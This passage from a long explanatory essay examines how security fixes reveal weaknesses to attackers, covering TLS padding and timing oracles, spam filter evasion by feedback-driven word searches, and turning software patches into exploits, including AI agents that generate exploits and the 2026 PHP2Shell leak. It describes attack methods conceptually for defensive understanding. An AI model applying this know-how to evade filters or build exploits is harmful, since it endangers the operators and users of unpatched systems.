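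Servers that sent identical error messages could still take different amounts of time to send them. Meyer, Somorovsky and colleagues (2014) recovered secrets from timing differences of 1 to 23 microseconds. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) described the Marvin attack, which used better statistics to break several implementations by timing alone. The iTnews article *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack* reported that Kario considered Mozilla's library still vulnerable after a patch. His employer, the software company Red Hat, later reported that most affected applications using OpenSSL had received workarounds, not complete fixes.

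### Did the repairs show researchers where to look?

There is some evidence that they did. Canvel and colleagues found the timing gap even easier to identify in the version of OpenSSL with merged errors than in earlier versions. The TLS standard noted that the 2003 repair "leaves a small timing channel", which the designers thought too small to exploit. AlFardan and Paterson quote that passage and then show that the channel could be exploited.

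I think researchers would probably have found the leaks anyway. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper already described a timing version of his attack, in which a server rejects a badly formatted message sooner because the server skips the signature check. So the idea behind the 2003 attack was in print before the repair it defeated. Another group independently noticed the Lucky Thirteen gap but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. Böck, Somorovsky and Young say in *The ROBOT Attack* that they used only minor variations of the original attack, and that the problem was "hiding in plain sight".

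Waiting would also have gained the defenders little. The standards and much of the code were public, so an attacker could study the weaknesses without an update, while every unrepaired server remained open to the easier attack. Although none of the repairs to CBC fully solved the problem, they did make attacks harder. Decrypting a random 8-byte block with an even chance of success took about 4,200 sessions in 2003, and a 16-byte block took 8.4 million in 2013.

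### Rejecting altered messages first

Vaudenay had proposed a more lasting solution in 2002, in which the sender adds the padding before computing the tag and the receiver checks the tag before looking at the padding. He had thought this was more protection than the problem needed until the cryptographer David Wagner found an attack on a less demanding scheme. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, also recommended authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with a check for alteration. The safest designs compute the tag over the encrypted message, so the receiver can reject an altered message without decrypting it. Bleichenbacher had ended his 1998 paper with similar advice.

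With this order, every altered message fails at the first step. If the tag is 16 bytes long, a random guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing. The server can report the failure openly because the attacker already expected it. It must still take the same time for every tag comparison, or the attacker could guess the tag byte by byte.

The earlier repairs tried to make two kinds of failure look alike, but each left some smaller difference. If the server checks the tag first, it never reaches the second kind. An attacker can still easily distinguish a genuine message from an altered one, but learns nothing about the secret from that difference.

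TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows only authenticated encryption and drops both CBC and the RSA exchange. The change took so long in large part because of compatibility. Authenticated encryption had been available since TLS 1.2, but in January 2013 only 11.4 percent of 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version. Böck and colleagues warned that an attacker may be able to use a vulnerable older server against TLS 1.3 connections. They advised operators to switch off RSA encryption altogether. About one percent of connections at the network company Cloudflare still used it. Some discontinued Cisco devices supported nothing else, and Cisco appeared to be using them for its own website.

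This remedy depends on a secret that the honest parties share and the attacker lacks. Honest users never send altered messages, so the server can reject all of them without inconveniencing those users. A spam filter, however, has to accept mail from strangers, and a spammer can send a genuine, unaltered message. An authentication tag could prove who sent it, but not whether anyone wants to read it, so the filter has to judge the content. The filter is useful only if it lets some messages through and stops others, and a spammer with an account at the same mail provider can see which ones arrive.

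## Email spam filters

How much spammers learn from seeing which messages arrive depends on how the filter classifies mail. Many filters of the early 2000s scored words. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in mail that people have labelled as spam and in mail they have labelled as legitimate. If "mortgage" occurs in 8 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 8. If "Thursday" occurs in 1 percent of spam and 4 percent of legitimate mail, finding it divides the odds by 4. The method is called naive because it combines these ratios as if words occurred independently of each other. The filter blocks the message if the resulting odds are above a threshold.

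Programmers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios:

score = log(*P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate)) + Σ log(*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)).

The first term is the odds that a message is spam before the filter examines its words, and the sum runs over the words in the message. Each word therefore has a fixed weight, positive if it is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail. With logarithms to base 2, "mortgage" has a weight of 3 and "Thursday" a weight of −2. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and the threshold is 2, a message containing only "mortgage" scores 3 and the filter blocks it. Adding "Thursday" lowers the score to 1, so the message passes. Adding words this way is called a "good word attack". The hard part for the spammer is finding out which words have large negative weights.

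### Finding the words

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming describes two attacks he made in 2004 on POPFile, a word-scoring filter he wrote. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, with no feedback, and only 0.04 percent of the modified messages got through. In the second, he sent one user 10,000 messages padded with random words. Each contained a web bug, an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message, so he knew a message had arrived when its image was requested. He used the words from those messages to train a second filter, and found a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter.

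The words that get spam past a filter differ from person to person. Graham-Cumming's included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a hotel in Berkshire for a conference. Sending thousands of messages to learn one person's vocabulary is not worth a spammer's effort. Wittel and Wu point out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that an organization that uses one filter for everybody is an easier target.

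Web bugs also gave spammers unreliable feedback. Wittel and Wu note that a request for the image shows only that something opened the message, which could still have been in a spam folder. Mail programs soon began to block these images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, welcomed a Windows update that stopped Outlook Express from loading images in mail from strangers. A spammer could still attack a filter without feedback, though less effectively. In an online discussion of his test, Graham-Cumming (2004) said he had also collected uncommon words from web pages that mentioned his address, and that in his filter's data about 40 percent of them appeared only in legitimate mail.

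Another weakness of sending random batches of words is that the filter blocks nearly every test message, and the spammer learns very little from a blocked message. Lowd and Meek found a way around this in 2005. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight and compare the total with a threshold, but the maximum entropy filter sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek tested both filters on 10,000 later messages to different users. With the thresholds set so that each filter wrongly blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31 percent less spam.

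The attack begins with one message that passes the filter and one that it blocks. The spammer removes words from the first and adds words from the second, one at a time, until the verdict changes, which produces a message that is barely blocked. The spammer then adds a single dictionary word to that message and sends it again. If it passes, the word is good. Each test message checks one word, and the spammer can stop after finding as many good words as they want.

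A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words. The spammer adds a spam-like word to the barely blocked message and then tries each good word with it. Any good word that still gets the message through must outweigh the spam-like word. By repeating this with different spam-like words, the spammer can sort the good words roughly by strength.

Lowd and Meek compared both searches with an attack that used no feedback, in which the spammer picked words common in ordinary English but rare in spam. The table shows how many words the spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

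| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| First good words found | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was easier to attack with feedback than naive Bayes. It gave some words very large weights, and the best single word against it supplied 63 percent of what a typical blocked message needed to pass, compared with 13 percent for the best word against naive Bayes.

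The figures without feedback somewhat understate the spammer's difficulty, because a spammer who can't see the filter's verdicts wouldn't know which source of words to choose. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where a spammer using them would have needed 735 words instead of 149. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them.

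Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Against naive Bayes, it takes about 59,000 more test messages and reduces the number of words needed by 30. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### Noise and retraining

One possible defense is to make some verdicts wrong at random so that the spammer can't trust them. Lowd and Meek expected this to fail because the spammer can repeat the test, which is also why random delays fail in TLS. If one verdict in ten is wrong, independently of the others, a spammer who sends every test five times and goes with the majority will be misled less than 1 percent of the time. The shorter search against naive Bayes would then take about 15,000 messages instead of 3,000. Meanwhile,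 the filter would deliver a tenth of the spam it recognized and block a tenth of the good mail.

The operator could limit the damage by adding errors only near the threshold, where the spammer searches. But inconsistent verdicts would then show the spammer that a message was close to the threshold, which is what the spammer tries to find out in the first stage of the attack. The operator could also look for lists of unrelated words, but this would not work for long, since a spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain the right words.

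Frequent retraining was the only defense Lowd and Meek found effective. In a set of 5,000 messages, they padded each spam message with words from a list of 1,000 good ones until it passed the filter. If 100 extra words were not enough, they used the original message instead. They then added all 5,000 messages to the training data, copying them up to 100 times so that the old data would not outweigh them. Then they attacked the old and retrained filters with a separate 5,000 messages, using the same word lists.

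Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63 percent less spam when the attack used the first good words and 87 percent less when it used the best. Maximum entropy blocked over 99 percent less with either list. After retraining, both filters blocked within 1.4 percent of the amount they had blocked with no attack. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on their test data, which makes the result look a little better, but the effect is far too large for that to explain it.

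To stop an attack, a filter's retraining data has to include that attack. Wittel and Wu padded a short spam message with 100 common English words, and the SpamBayes filter classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. After they trained it on the unpadded message, it still accepted 735. Another filter, CRM114, blocked every version from the start, so some of these results depend heavily on the filter.

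Lowd and Meek's experiment did not test whether a filter can retrain faster than a spammer can find new words. They "assume (and hope!)" that it can. Their spammer found the words by querying the original filter, then used the same lists after the update without sending any test messages to the retrained filter. By their count, a new search takes 3,000 to 4,000 messages, and a spammer can send many of them at once. A spammer might therefore be able to run a new search every day against a large provider that retrains daily.

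Even so, this kind of update reveals less than the marketplace's rule against text in pictures, which left the watch seller's other tricks intact. The spammer had only a list of words, and retraining made it useless. They can see that the old words have stopped working, but they can't work out from that which new ones to try.

### Publishing the rules

The makers of SpamAssassin, a free filter, had to decide whether to let spammers read their rules. The project is open source, so anyone can download them. Volunteers write the rules by hand, including one that looks for misspellings such as "Viaggra". Each rule that matches adds points to a message, and the filter normally treats a total of 5 as spam.

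In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Justin Mason (2005), one of the filter's developers, examined how long a public rule stayed useful. The rule recognized an odd format in the text separating the parts of a message, and it matched 17 percent of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it on 15 May 2004, the developers added it to the public source code the next day, and they released it to users in mid-September. If spammers had been watching the source code, the rule should have started to fail in late May. Instead, it remained about as effective for the four months before release and then declined slowly. In May 2005, a year after the rule became public, it still caught a good share of spam.

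Mason suggested that the rule lasted because many spammers used pirated copies of their software and couldn't get updates, and because SpamAssassin may have mattered little to them compared with a big provider such as AOL. He chose this rule to show that some successful rules last, so it isn't evidence of how long a typical one does.

Another contributor, Loren Wilton, had seen the opposite. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a page of discussion among the developers, Wilton says that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually lost about 80 percent of its effectiveness within 16 hours and was nearly useless within a week. By Wilton's account, discussing how a rule worked did no harm, and neither did including it in the files that anyone could download, which Wilton found strange. One explanation is that a post on the list singles out one rule as new and effective, whereas a release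 contains hundreds, and the spammer has to work out which ones matter. The type of rule probably matters too, since a spammer can reword a sentence in a minute but may need new software to change how a message is put together. Wilton was recalling experience and gave no counts.

Spammers got around AOL's filter even though it was secret. Around 2002, they began adding random text to their messages to defeat filters that recognize many copies of the same message by a short fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that public fingerprint systems had prompted the change. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, they later learned from the documentation for a spamming program that the real target was a similar system that AOL had kept secret. The spammers had worked out how to evade it by trial and error, possibly with test accounts at AOL. By assuming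 that their own moves had caused the spammers' change, the developers had made the defender's version of a mistake described earlier.

Mason's answer to the secrecy problem was to publish new rules faster. He would keep information secret if it could help convict a spammer, but saw little point in hiding a rule to gain a few months of better filtering at a few sites. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* describes a compromise in which developers can keep a new rule unpublished while they experiment with it. It also says that published rules eventually fail through "normal attrition".

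### Did spammers react, or did spam just change?

In a much larger study, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran the full rule sets of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For each release, they counted how many of its new rules matched the average message in each period. For every release except the newest, the new rules matched less and less of the spam sent after they came out. The researchers thought this suggested that spammers notice when a filter has detected their tactics and switch to others.

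A filter's effectiveness would peak just before release and then fall even if spammers never looked at it, because developers write rules to match the spam they already have. If spammers abandoned 30 percent of their techniques each year for reasons unrelated to filters, such as a new product or mailing program, 70 percent of the techniques targeted by this year's rules would still be in use next year and 49 percent the year after. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that each release performed best on spam from the year before it came out, except the oldest, which had no earlier release to compete with.

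The most striking figure has the same problem. For more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, the January 2007 release was the best of the six at recognizing it, but this was true for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. Some of this drop must come from the 2009 release rather than from a fast reaction by spammers, because the measure compares releases with one another. The developers of the 2009 release had already seen the spam of 2007 when they wrote its rules.

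Other studies confirm that spam changes a lot over time. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, ran SpamAssassin on 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007. About 51 percent of the techniques SpamAssassin looks for died out or hardly appeared, and 31 percent persisted. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, found that even the subject matter kept shifting over 15 years, from business news to software, adult products and medicine. But spammers faced filters throughout both periods, so neither study can show how much spam would have changed without them.

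The histories of individual techniques are more informative, but they are mixed. Forged message identifiers that imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23 percent of spam to 1 percent after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13 percent to 1 percent. Illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1 percent to 5 percent despite a new rule against them. The use of web formatting code to disguise words began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin introduced rules for it in 2004. Other filters may have driven spammers away from it, or it may have gone out of fashion.

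A convincing test would take effective rules of the same age, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If the published rules failed faster, the difference would measure the effect of publication. Wilton's comparison of posted and unposted rules is the closest public evidence to this, and it suggests that some spammers reacted within hours, though Mason's rule shows that many did not. Calais Guerra and colleagues also found spam from several generations circulating at any one time, which fits a mixture of fast and slow spammers.

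That mixture makes it risky for developers to remove old rules. The 2009 release dropped 253 rules and added 92. In 2010, a growing share of spam was easier to recognize with the 2007 rules. The researchers suspected that some spammers had gone back to an old tactic because the new release no longer checked for it.

Some spammers used a public filter more directly, by testing their own messages against it. In August 2010, researchers obtained servers belonging to Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that had at one point sent almost half of the world's spam. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues report in *The Underground Economy of Spam* that each control server had its own copy of SpamAssassin. Cutwail's software automatically ran every new message through the filter, and the spammer could adjust the wording until it passed. With a private copy, a spammer can test as many messages as they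 like without any defender seeing the tests.

The copy did not help with blocklists, which are shared lists of computers known to send spam, because the lists changed too fast. The hijacked machines had to keep checking whether they were listed. About 13 percent were on at least one list after one hour online, 75 percent after six hours, and about 90 percent after 18 hours.

### Gmail's case for speed

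Gmail's engineers relied on information of this second kind, which spammers cannot download and which soon goes out of date. Hearn (2014), who worked on Google's Gmail anti-abuse team for more than four years, describes the system in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*. The filter gave each sender a reputation from 0 to 100. A score of 70 meant that about 30 percent of the sender's mail appeared to be spam. The scores were moving averages of users' reports and the filter's own verdicts, with the reports weighted much more heavily. Google later scored other features of a message too, such as the sites it linked to.

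A new sender has no reputation, so Gmail had to let some of its mail through to learn whether it was spam. Spammers therefore tried to send as much as possible before their reputation scores reflected it. The first version of the scoring system calculated scores in batches and took hours, so Google replaced it with one that updated them continuously. Hearn says spammers will "outrun" even a system whose scores settle in three minutes.

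The economics are simple. Suppose a spammer sends *r* messages a minute, earns *v* from each one delivered, and has *T* minutes before the filter catches up. Let *c* be the cost of replacing whatever the filter then blocks. A campaign makes money if

*r* × *v* × *T* > *c*.

If 1,000 Gmail accounts together send 10,000 messages a minute, and the spammer earns $1 per thousand delivered, the spammer makes $10 a minute. A filter that takes four hours to block the messages lets the spammer earn $2,400, while one that takes three minutes lets them earn $30. Hearn says that Gmail accounts cost spammers about $25 per thousand when his team began to fight automated sign-ups, and about four times as much later. Against the three-minute filter, the spammer would make a $5 profit at the first price and lose $70 at the second. Raising the price of accounts gives the defender more time to block the messages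 before the spammer makes a profit, in this case ten minutes instead of two and a half.

Gmail also raised *c* by linking penalties. If a known bad link appeared in mail from an unknown address, the address got a bad reputation too, and a known bad address did the same to unknown links. A spammer had to replace every feature at once, because one they overlooked could ruin all the others. The verdicts also became less useful, because when the links, addresses and domains all stopped working at the same time, the spammer couldn't easily tell which one had given the campaign away and had to buy new ones for every test.

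Many of the features that Gmail scored were also secret. Hearn says that spam filters "rely quite heavily on security through obscurity, because it works well". A secret can be worth keeping even if spammers will eventually discover it. Spammers discovered AOL's secrets through trial and error, but Gmail made each trial expensive.

Spammers also could not avoid including their own link, since customers had to be able to reach the shop. They tried disguising links and asking readers to put them back together, but many readers couldn't or wouldn't. They bought cheap domains in bulk, and then hid behind blogs and link-shortening services with good reputations. Each step lost them customers or added to their expenses. Hearn concluded that Gmail had won the spam war, "for now, at least". He was judging his own team's work and gives few measurements, but he took the account prices from a Russian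 shop that sold accounts.

Google's engineers also limited what spammers could see. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, says that a determined campaign can change its source and content every hour, so a filter has to learn quickly from a few examples. It also says that Gmail did not sort the spam folder by score, though this would have helped users find legitimate mail there, because spammers regularly tested their messages on Gmail and the order would have shown them how close each one had come to passing. Exact scores would reveal even more, because in a filter that adds up word weights, a spammer who could see the total could measure the weight of any word with one extra message. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who saw only yes-or-no verdicts, needed about 62,000 messages to roughly rank 23,000 words.

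For years, Google showed legitimate bulk senders their reputations through a service called Postmaster Tools, but it stopped doing so on 30 September 2025. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* says the replacement for its old data service will keep every function except domain and IP address reputation. Writing for the e-mail company Twilio in *Gmail to Retire Domain & IP Reputation in Postmaster Tools*, Kittle, Sumrak and O'Sullivan attribute the change to the risk that spammers would exploit the scores. Senders can still see how often Gmail's users mark their mail as spam, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. That tells an honest company whether people want its mail, but reveals less than the reputation scores did about how the filter judges it.

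Speed is also still a priority. In October 2026 Laurie Richardson, who heads trust and safety at Google, explained to the Mexican magazine *Expansión* how AI was changing the speed at which the company detects abuse and corrects its own systems. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reports that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day. The number that get through would be a better measure of whether Gmail or the attackers are winning.

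### No feedback and frequent retraining

Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that defenders should make sure spammers receive no feedback and should retrain their filters regularly. An update may show spammers what the defender noticed, but only if they can find out which messages arrive. Defenders who block that feedback can therefore retrain as often as they like without giving anything away.

In practice, defenders can reduce the feedback but not eliminate it. An individual can block remote images and stop their mail program from confirming which messages they read. But a webmail provider has to give accounts to strangers, any of whom may be a spammer checking which messages reach the inbox. Some mail servers also give spammers feedback unnecessarily. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that 3.5 percent of mail servers sent Cutwail's machines an error identifying the content as spam.

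When some feedback is unavoidable, retraining makes it less valuable. Suppose a spammer needs 3,000 test messages to find a list of good words. If the list works for a month, the spammer can use it on a month of mail, but if the filter retrains every day, the list may help for only a day. Limiting feedback and retraining make each other more effective, because the spammer has to work harder for each verdict and has less time to use it.

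Retraining has a different weakness because spammers write some of the training data. Graham-Cumming tested this on a filter that automatically learned from every message it classified. He repeatedly sent it spam containing a single made-up word, a different one each time, to dilute the evidence against the real spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 out of 3,417 spam messages through, so the attack was hardly practical. Hearn describes an easier method, in which spammers opened Gmail accounts and marked their own mail as "not spam". Expensive accounts help here too, because each false vote then costs the spammer money.

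The two recommendations conflict when the update is a narrow rule against one trick. A rule against one phrase, put into effect the day after the phrase appears, shows the spammer exactly what to change, whereas retraining on thousands of messages shifts many weights at once. The defender can hide the rule by releasing it with others, though this delays it somewhat.

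## Software patches

A software company has to send its update to every customer, including some attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw the update fixes. Spammers, by contrast, have to work out from the outside how an update has changed a spam filter, because the filter runs on its operator's own machines.

A missing length check is a typical case. If a program sets aside 100 bytes for a customer's name and copies in a longer one, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take over the machine. An attacker who finds the new line that rejects names over 100 bytes knows that every older copy will mishandle such names.

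Releasing a patch increases the danger to people who have not installed it, because anyone who can read the difference between the old and new code can find the flaw. Before the release, only attackers who had found the flaw independently were a threat. The *exposure window*, the time during which attackers can know of a flaw while some systems are still unpatched, therefore becomes more dangerous for most users on the day the fix comes out.

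### Working backwards from the fix

Defenders compare patches too. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes the flaw behind Blaster, a worm that infected Windows computers. The flaw's discoverers refused to publish details, so a company that sold intrusion detection compared Microsoft's patch with the old code, built its own exploit and used it to write a rule for detecting attacks. Software makers change as little as they can when they fix a flaw, which makes the relevant lines fairly easy to find.

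In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do part of the work of turning a patch into an exploit. Their example is a program that reads a whole number, adds 2 if it is even and 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum that reaches 2³² wraps round to zero. If the input is 2³² − 1, which is odd, the program adds 3, gets 2, and reserves 2 bytes for data that needs about four billion.

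The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the input. Only three inputs fail it: 2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1. A random guess has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of being one of them, but an attacker who has the patch can calculate them, because an input that fails the new check probably breaks the old program.

The researchers' system used an existing tool to list the differences between two versions of a program and picked out the newly added checks. It then wrote a formula describing the inputs that would reach a check and fail it, and passed it to a program that searches for solutions. It ran the old version on each input it found to test whether anything went wrong. The researchers tested the system on patches for five Microsoft programs. The times below are for the fastest method that worked in each case and include the time taken to compare the versions.

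| Patched component | Effect of the generated input on the old version | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Memory routine used by Internet Explorer | Crash, or control of the program after repeated attempts | 378 seconds |
| Web server filter | Access to files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| Network group messages | Frozen computer | 186 seconds |
| Windows graphics | Crash, or control after repeated attempts | 119 seconds |
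| PNG image reader | Crash, or control after repeated attempts | 131 seconds |

Brumley and colleagues knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. However, they had chosen flaws that suited their method, which needs a patch that adds a check. It would fail if the developers had instead fixed the program by reserving more memory.

Distributing a patch gradually can help attackers. Microsoft staggered its downloads to avoid overloading its servers, and one study found that it took about 24 hours for 80 percent of the addresses using Windows Update to check for a new patch. An attacker among the first to receive the patch could have an exploit ready before most machines had the chance to download it.

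How much attackers gain by writing an exploit quickly depends on how fast owners install the patch. Suppose 20 percent of machines remain unpatched after one day, 4 percent after two, and so on. If attackers have an exploit as soon as the patch appears, the average machine is exposed for 1/ln 5 days, or about 15 hours. If they need a day to write one, four-fifths of the machines are already safe and the average exposure is about 3 hours, one-fifth as long. But where many owners take months to update, or never do, a day's difference in the attackers' speed hardly matters.

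### How much of an exploit was it?

Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit, so a crash was enough. Errata Security objected that a working attack takes five steps:

1. Find the relevant change.
2. Work out which inputs to the changed function trigger the flaw.
3. Build a file or network message that reaches that function.
4. Turn the failure into control of the machine.
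5. Adapt the attack to different versions of the target.

According to Errata Security, the paper's method automated only the second step, which usually takes a few minutes by hand, while the fourth step can take several days.

The objection is mostly fair. For the components they attacked through recorded runs, the researchers started with an ordinary web page, message or image that already led the program to the changed code, so a person had done much of the third step. But they gained control of three of the programs by repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to suit it. Their web server exploit also needed no fourth step, because the attack consisted of reading the protected files.

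Errata Security expected somebody to have a fully working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch anyway, and its own staff wrote such exploits a couple of times a month. Ollmann (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, reported that the prices criminals paid were rising for exploits that came out within hours of a patch and falling to very low levels for those that came out a day or two later. He doubted that criminals would invest in an automatic tool when skilled people could already supply exploits quickly enough.

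### Finding the fix before its release

Open-source developers often put a fix into the public code before any user can install it. An attacker who recognizes the fix can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Firefox's developers worked this way when Barth, Li, Rubinstein and Song studied them in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, as did those of Chromium, Apache, the Linux kernel and OpenSSL.

The attacker still has to pick these fixes out from the many other changes, but in Firefox the description of each change usually included a bug report number. Most reports were public, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, restricted access to those about security flaws, so anyone who looked up the number and was refused access could guess that the change was a security fix. Attackers had already used such links between changes and bug reports to identify undisclosed flaws. Barth and colleagues calculated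 that the method would have exposed at least one unreleased fix on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3's development.

Mozilla responded by making the descriptions less informative. Barth and colleagues then trained a classifier on other details, such as who had written each change. It was far from reliable, but an attacker needs only one correct guess and can check it by reading the code. Over eight months, an attacker who examined up to two of the highest-ranked changes a day would have spent about five more months knowing of an unreleased fix. The researchers concluded that hiding further details would not help much, and that projects should keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them.

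### Do attacks rise after a patch?

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used attack records to examine how often flaws were attacked, which a study of what attackers could learn cannot show. On average, flaws that were public and patched were attacked more than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch.

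That comparison alone does not show that patches cause attacks, since patched flaws have usually been public for longer. When the researchers accounted for time, patches for flaws that were already public reduced attacks, while patches for secret flaws produced a spike in attacks that then declined. This is what one would expect if attackers learn from patches, because patching a public flaw mainly removes targets, while patching a secret one also reveals that the flaw exists.

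### Faster exploits and incomplete fixes

The time attackers need has fallen sharply since then. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days for 2018–19 to 5 days for 2023. The average leaves out flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, as well as the majority of flaws, which nobody exploits.

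AI models have made the work cheap. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave a group of AI agents the public information about 841 known flaws, which often includes the patch. For 428 of the flaws, or 51 percent, the agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced an exploit that passed an automatic check, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. These were demonstrations in a test environment, so they do not address Errata Security's point about the last two steps. But models have improved considerably since, and they can help with those steps as well. In October 2026, Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language, said that anyone could now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before, even without the source code (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

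Faster attackers also make an incomplete patch more dangerous, because the patch draws attention to code that is still vulnerable. In May 2025, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but attackers could bypass them. On 18 July the Dutch firm Eye Security noticed a wave of break-ins that used variants of the original attack, and Microsoft began releasing stronger fixes two days later. Eye Security eventually counted more than 400 compromised systems.

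The July patch may have helped attackers find the variants, but some attackers had evidently learned of the weakness elsewhere. Microsoft later traced the first attempts to exploit the original flaws to 7 July, the day before the patch. Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether details had leaked from its programme for warning security firms in advance.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP emergency of October 2026 also began before the patch. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the language, and two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the better-known flaw to 2024. If a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP abandoned an operation halfway and later treated the unfinished data as valid. A developer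 noticed signs of this while repairing something else. Nobody could demonstrate an attack, and the security team could not agree on a fix because every option risked breaking other software or creating new problems.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The repair took ten weeks. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the proposed fix to 25 September and its final version to 18 October. The fix changed 390 files because any code in PHP that requested memory might have relied on the old behaviour. Dusch said that missing one such place would have been a problem.

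PHP's developers publish source code, but most servers run packages prepared by others, such as Debian, Red Hat and the suppliers of ready-made system images. Nearly 100 vendors therefore received the fix under an embargo, agreeing to publish nothing before Thursday 22 October. Firewall companies, including Cloudflare, prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

News of the flaw began to leak almost a week early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives the account of Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, which supplies secure software packages. On Friday 16 October, a researcher told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, its staff found the flaw by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. They had no patch to compare, but the tip had told them which program to search.

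On 17 October, one of Amazon's decoy computers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws through an anonymizing network. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports on the case, quotes Amazon as saying it did not know how the attacker had obtained the information or whether any of the attempts it saw would have worked on a real system.

The flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. Screenshots of an anonymous forum post spread, along with a picture of Calif's exploit tool, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. A forum user later said they had broken the embargo by accident, unaware of the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Decoys run by the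 security firm OffSeq received their first request resembling an attack at 21:57 that day, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

The leak frightened defenders but left them without clear guidance. Daubois says the most widely repeated advice, to switch off a setting for tracking uploads, applied only to the second flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the first workaround listed in the official notice for the other flaw. Some of the evidence was also misleading. Dusch checked several screenshots of supposed exploits and found that the exploits worked only against specially modified test systems.

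On Wednesday 21 October, Amazon saw attempted attacks by what appeared to be several different attackers between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC. Chainguard published its fixed packages at 07:41, and everyone else published theirs at 14:00. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), site operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) found that mass attempts began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions.

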